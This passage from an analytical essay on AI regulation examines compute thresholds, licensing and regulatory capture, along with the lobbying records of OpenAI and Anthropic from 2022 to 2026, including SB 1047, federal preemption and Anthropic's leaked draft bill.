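Anthropic's thresholds for revenue and research spending reverse the result. A start-up with little revenue and a $14 million training run pays nothing, while the leader still pays its $5 million, so the rule gives the start-up a small advantage. If the start-up's revenue passes $500 million, it has to start paying, but $5 million is then at most 1% of its revenue. A lab with no sales that spends $1 billion a year on research would pay 0.5% of that budget.

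A threshold that rises with the compute behind the leading models would also reduce the burden on companies that just cross it. Suppose the law sets the threshold at a tenth of that compute. When the leaders use 10^27 operations, the threshold is 10^26, and a company that just crosses it pays an extra 3.6%. Once the leaders reach 10^28, the threshold rises to 10^27, and a company that just crosses it pays an extra 0.4%. The drawback is that the exemption covers larger and larger models while dangerous capabilities get cheaper to develop.

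The $5 million figure is the weakest assumption here. Anthropic wants covered developers to publish a risk report every six months, hire an outside evaluator, test their own defences regularly and protect their models against thieves and disloyal employees. Most of the reporting would cost a large company about as much as a small one. Security could be far more expensive, especially against a hostile state. If it cost $100 million a year, that would be 20% of revenue for a company that had just reached $500 million, but only about 0.15% of the $65 billion Anthropic was on course to earn in 2026. At that price the rule would shield the leaders from their nearest challengers, even with start-ups exempt. However, Anthropic proposes scaling security to the harm a theft could cause, which would help a challenger with a less dangerous model.

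### Licences and competition

Sacks has also accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a "DMV for AI"*, replied that licensing does not necessarily lead to regulatory capture and that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

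Airlines, one of Stigler's own examples, support Kahn's argument. Until 1978, a new American airline needed a safety certificate from one agency and permission to fly its routes from the Civil Aeronautics Board. It had to persuade the Board that the public needed the service, and existing airlines could argue that it didn't. Congress then phased out the Board's control over routes and fares but kept the safety certificates, and new airlines entered the market within a few years. Safety licensing was compatible with competition, and the real obstacle had been the Board's power to protect existing airlines.

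Medicines are a more mixed case. Small biotech firms discover many new drugs even though the Food and Drug Administration requires long and expensive trials. But they often sell the drug, or the whole company, to a large manufacturer that can afford the last stages of testing. New drugs still reach the market, but large firms end up owning many of them.

An AI agency could avoid the Civil Aeronautics Board's mistake if the law allowed it to consider only safety. Anthropic's options for limiting an agency's power include a rule that no developer may gain or lose for reasons unrelated to its model's evaluation record or dangerous capabilities. That would stop officials from deciding that the country has enough AI companies, but it would do less about delay. If approval takes three months, a large lab can keep selling its existing models while it waits, but a new company whose only model is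 under review has nothing to sell.

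## The charge that the labs wanted weak rules, and what their lobbying shows

Critics who worry about the harm AI already does tend to suspect that the labs talked about licences for future systems so that legislators would leave current products alone. This is a different plan from the one Ng and LeCun described.

### Rules for models that didn't exist yet

An obvious starting point for the charge is that OpenAI's licensing proposal exempted GPT-4. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice or a hiring tool that ranks women lower can do harm even if it runs on an ordinary model. Legislators have limited time, and debating whether a future model could copy itself leaves them less of it for these problems.

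A month before Altman testified, the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued that rules should cover existing models. Its April 2023 brief, *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks, Should Not Be Excluded From the EU's AI Act*, pointed out that the original developer makes choices about data and design that later customers can't undo. Rules that apply only to the customer therefore miss the source of many problems. The institute also warned against letting developers escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.

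The same complaint came up again in 2026. OpenAI's federal blueprint, published that June, defines safety in terms of catastrophes, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over an AI system. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that this leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, which drive most AI regulation and cost companies with products on the market money every year. It called the narrow definition defensible, because it covers the worst outcomes, but also convenient for the labs.

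The labs can answer that a law on catastrophic risk doesn't stop anyone from passing a law on hiring tools. That's true, so to show that the labs wanted weak rules, critics need evidence that they worked against binding ones, not just that they chose to emphasise catastrophic risk.

Many specialists believe the labs wanted weak rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about regulatory capture. The experts worried mainly that it would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its control of information.

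These numbers count the experts who mentioned each channel and don't measure how often that channel changed a law. The researchers selected only 17 people, who can't represent the whole field. The study is good evidence of what informed observers feared in 2024, but weaker evidence of what companies did.

### What each explanation predicts

A company's motives are hard to observe, but the three explanations lead to different expectations about its lobbying.

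| If the lab mainly wants... | Threshold | Duties | State laws | When a binding bill is about to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A moat | Low and fixed, so that it catches challengers as computing gets cheaper | Costly for everyone covered | No need to override strict ones | Supports it if rivals would suffer more |
| Weak rules | High enough to spare current products | Voluntary, or with no power to stop a release | Override them | Opposes it or asks for a softer version |
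| Protection from AI risk | Wherever the danger begins | Binding, including on itself | Override them only with something stronger | Keeps supporting it, even at a cost |

The last column is the most useful because supporting a hypothetical law commits a company to nothing. A sincere company might still oppose a bill because it was badly written, so one refusal is weak evidence of insincerity. Bad drafting is a less plausible explanation for several refusals in a row.

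### OpenAI's record

OpenAI was lobbying the EU before it released ChatGPT. In September 2022 it sent EU officials a white paper on the draft AI Act. *TIME* obtained the paper through freedom-of-information requests and reported on it in June 2023 under the headline *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The draft law put heavy duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and some legislators wanted to treat general-purpose models as high-risk too. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, though customers could put it to high-risk uses. The company told *TIME* that officials had asked for its views and that the draft law had changed a lot since then.

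OpenAI's request for lighter treatment of a product it was already selling is the best early evidence for the charge that the labs wanted weak rules. But its argument wasn't a pretext. IBM's Montgomery took the same view before the Senate, and many people with no products to sell agree with her.

Eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. He took this back two days later.

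The next test was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans. It had no licensing requirement, so it was less strict than what Altman had asked for in 2023. OpenAI opposed it anyway. In a letter dated 21 August, a week before the decisive votes, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Kwon wanted the federal government to write the rules. Wiener replied that Kwon hadn't criticised any of the bill's provisions in the letter.

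Kwon's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's earlier proposal for a federal agency. But Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so the practical alternative to SB 1047 was no binding rule.

OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House is stronger evidence for the charge. The company asked the federal government to override state AI laws and offered a voluntary partnership in return, which is what one would expect from a lab that wanted weak rules.

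When Altman went back to the Senate that May, he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*. His 2023 testimony had mentioned AI safety dozens of times, but Goldman found it notably absent this time. When Senator Ted Cruz asked about requiring government approval in advance, as Cruz said Europe did, Altman said it would be "disastrous". Two years earlier he had volunteered a plan for an agency that would give or refuse such approval.

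The hearing's focus on competition with China explains some of the difference, and Altman had already warned in 2023 that an agency might slow America down. He may also have changed his mind. But in 2023 he had said that licensing was for models more capable than those then in use, and by 2025 OpenAI was selling such models. If the company had sincerely wanted them licensed, its support for licensing should have grown by then.

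By the summer of 2026 OpenAI had moved part of the way back. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, welcomed frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a national standard. The June blueprint would turn the common parts of those laws into federal law and add annual outside audits. It would also require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before release. These duties would be binding, which is more than OpenAI offered in 2025.

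CAISI's job, though, would be to recommend changes and "not to approve or block deployments". If it missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the rule would constrain developers least when the evaluators were busiest, and suggested a limited extension instead of automatic permission. Developers would have to publish CAISI's findings and could still be liable for severe harm. That might be enough for most risks, but not for a pandemic, which a lawsuit couldn't reverse.

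Under the blueprint, Congress would also override state laws on the same risks. The Institute worried that this could remove a working law years before its replacement was ready. SB 53 is already in force, but CAISI doesn't yet have methods for measuring some of the risks.

### Anthropic's record up to mid-2026

Anthropic's conduct on SB 1047 was better than OpenAI's but not faultless. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if legislators dropped a proposed state agency and greatly narrowed the state's power to punish developers before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted several of the changes. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom, in a letter dated the same day as OpenAI's, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company wasn't certain.

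Both the weak-rules explanation and the sincere one can claim this episode. Anthropic softened the bill, and it also gave it qualified support when Google, Meta and OpenAI were all against it. (Elon Musk, whose company xAI the bill would probably have covered, said California should probably pass it.)

In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to ban state AI rules for ten years. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 about three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote to Newsom that August to ask that California count a lab as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic also backed New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

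Anthropic gave up little by supporting these disclosure laws, but in June 2026 it asked for rules that would burden it more. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block dangerous models, with fines based on a company's worldwide revenue and higher fines for repeat offences. It said Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as its proposal. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the plan would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

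### Political money

The labs' executives have spent money on both sides. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million in commitments. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman and his wife, Anna, also gave $25 million to a group supporting President Trump. The Brockmans gave their own money, so their donations are weaker evidence about OpenAI than the company's letters are.

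Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

The attack on Bores doesn't fit the moat explanation very well. The RAISE Act covers only large developers, so someone who wanted regulation to hold back small rivals would have had little reason to spend money for or against it. The people behind Leading the Future were trying to prevent strict state regulation and said they wanted a single national approach.

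### The government restricts the labs

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. No lab had asked the government to intervene in this way. Lawfare described the Anthropic case in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. As the title indicates, the article treats the result as licensing in practice, though Congress had passed no licensing law.

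*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites *Politico*'s reporting that people at frontier companies thought this case-by-case approach did more damage than anything President Biden had proposed. Much of the industry had given heavily to Trump's campaign because he promised to leave AI alone, but now it wanted formal rules.

The episode counts against the idea that the leading labs controlled their regulator. The industries Stigler described got favours from the state, whereas Anthropic lost its best products for more than two weeks, which gave competitors a chance to win its customers. The episode is much weaker evidence of what the labs wanted, because a company can seek capture and fail. Capture could also still happen later, because every company has a reason to befriend an official who decides each case separately, without published criteria.

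It also created a fourth possible motive. After June 2026, a lab might want to limit the government's power because it feared arbitrary treatment, whatever it thought about rivals or risk. This motive matters for the most disputed document in this history.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

The draft bill that *Politico* published on 16 October 2026 annoyed David Sacks because he thought it covered too many companies, while safety advocates objected that it would do too little to those companies.

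Their main worry was the procedure for blocking a model. Stanciuc (2026) lists the conditions in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and it must involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

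Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would have to weigh how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

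Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model gives step-by-step help with a dangerous virus, but nobody knows of a plot to use it. The possible harm is far above 50 deaths, but good lawyers could spend weeks debating whether it is *imminent*. If the model is open-weight, copies would have spread widely by then.

The evaluators would be private and would register with Commerce. The lab could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. If they found an imminent risk, they would have 72 hours to report it. But they wouldn't need a licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

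The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including the three laws Anthropic had backed. It would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. State legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thought the draft would probably make it even harder to get a court order against a frontier model.

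The advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The act would override much the same state laws, so Anthropic wasn't unusual in that respect. But the act sets standards and licensing requirements for evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim judged that Anthropic's draft would make it much harder to block a model, but preferred its provisions on company security, failures of containment and AI that automates AI research.

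Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his answer at length. Cimino said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's June framework as legislation and that the draft didn't contain everything the company wanted. He said Anthropic would rewrite the part on state laws to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He wanted courts to act quickly on blocking in an emergency, as they can with dangerous workplaces, but also to guard against abuse of the power. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law, and he was open to changing them.

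Some parts of this reply are stronger than others. California's law uses those figures to define the risks a company must plan for and report on. In the draft they became part of the test for stopping a model, where a high figure limits the government far more. Mowshowitz thought the workplace comparison failed too, because a mistake with frontier AI may be irreversible. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and defend the decision in court immediately afterwards.

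In December Amodei said he hadn't read the legislative text and that his team had gone further than it was supposed to, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He accepted that the language on state laws was too broad and said Anthropic's position hadn't changed.

The June framework lends him some support. It proposed standards for evaluators and only "surgical" limits on the states, so the draft contradicted the company's published policy. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also went well beyond the draft. It proposed legislation that would embed evaluators inside the labs and limit how fast AI could improve itself. These public demands are hard to reconcile with the charge that Anthropic secretly wanted weak rules all along.

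Still, this is the draft Anthropic gave lawmakers. Its caution about blocking models wasn't new, since in 2024 the company had also asked California to limit enforcement before any harm occurred. Hashim read the draft as an attempt at self-protection by a company that a capricious government had targeted. That seems the most plausible explanation for the court procedure, but it explains the self-certified evaluators much less well, because requiring licensed evaluators wouldn't have given the government any more power to take Anthropic's models away.

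### What the lobbying achieved

OpenAI got some of what it wanted in Europe. The text that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 didn't treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, but Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter rules, and nobody can say whose arguments worked. The final law then added separate duties for such models, with a compute threshold low enough to cover a model as large as GPT-4. If the lobbying was meant to keep current products free of binding rules, it failed in Europe.

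The efforts to override state laws had also failed by July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill.

The labs that opposed SB 1047 got the result they asked for. California went another year without a frontier law, and the one it then passed was milder. But Newsom heard from many other opponents, including members of Congress from his own party, and he gave a reason for the veto that OpenAI had not offered. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.
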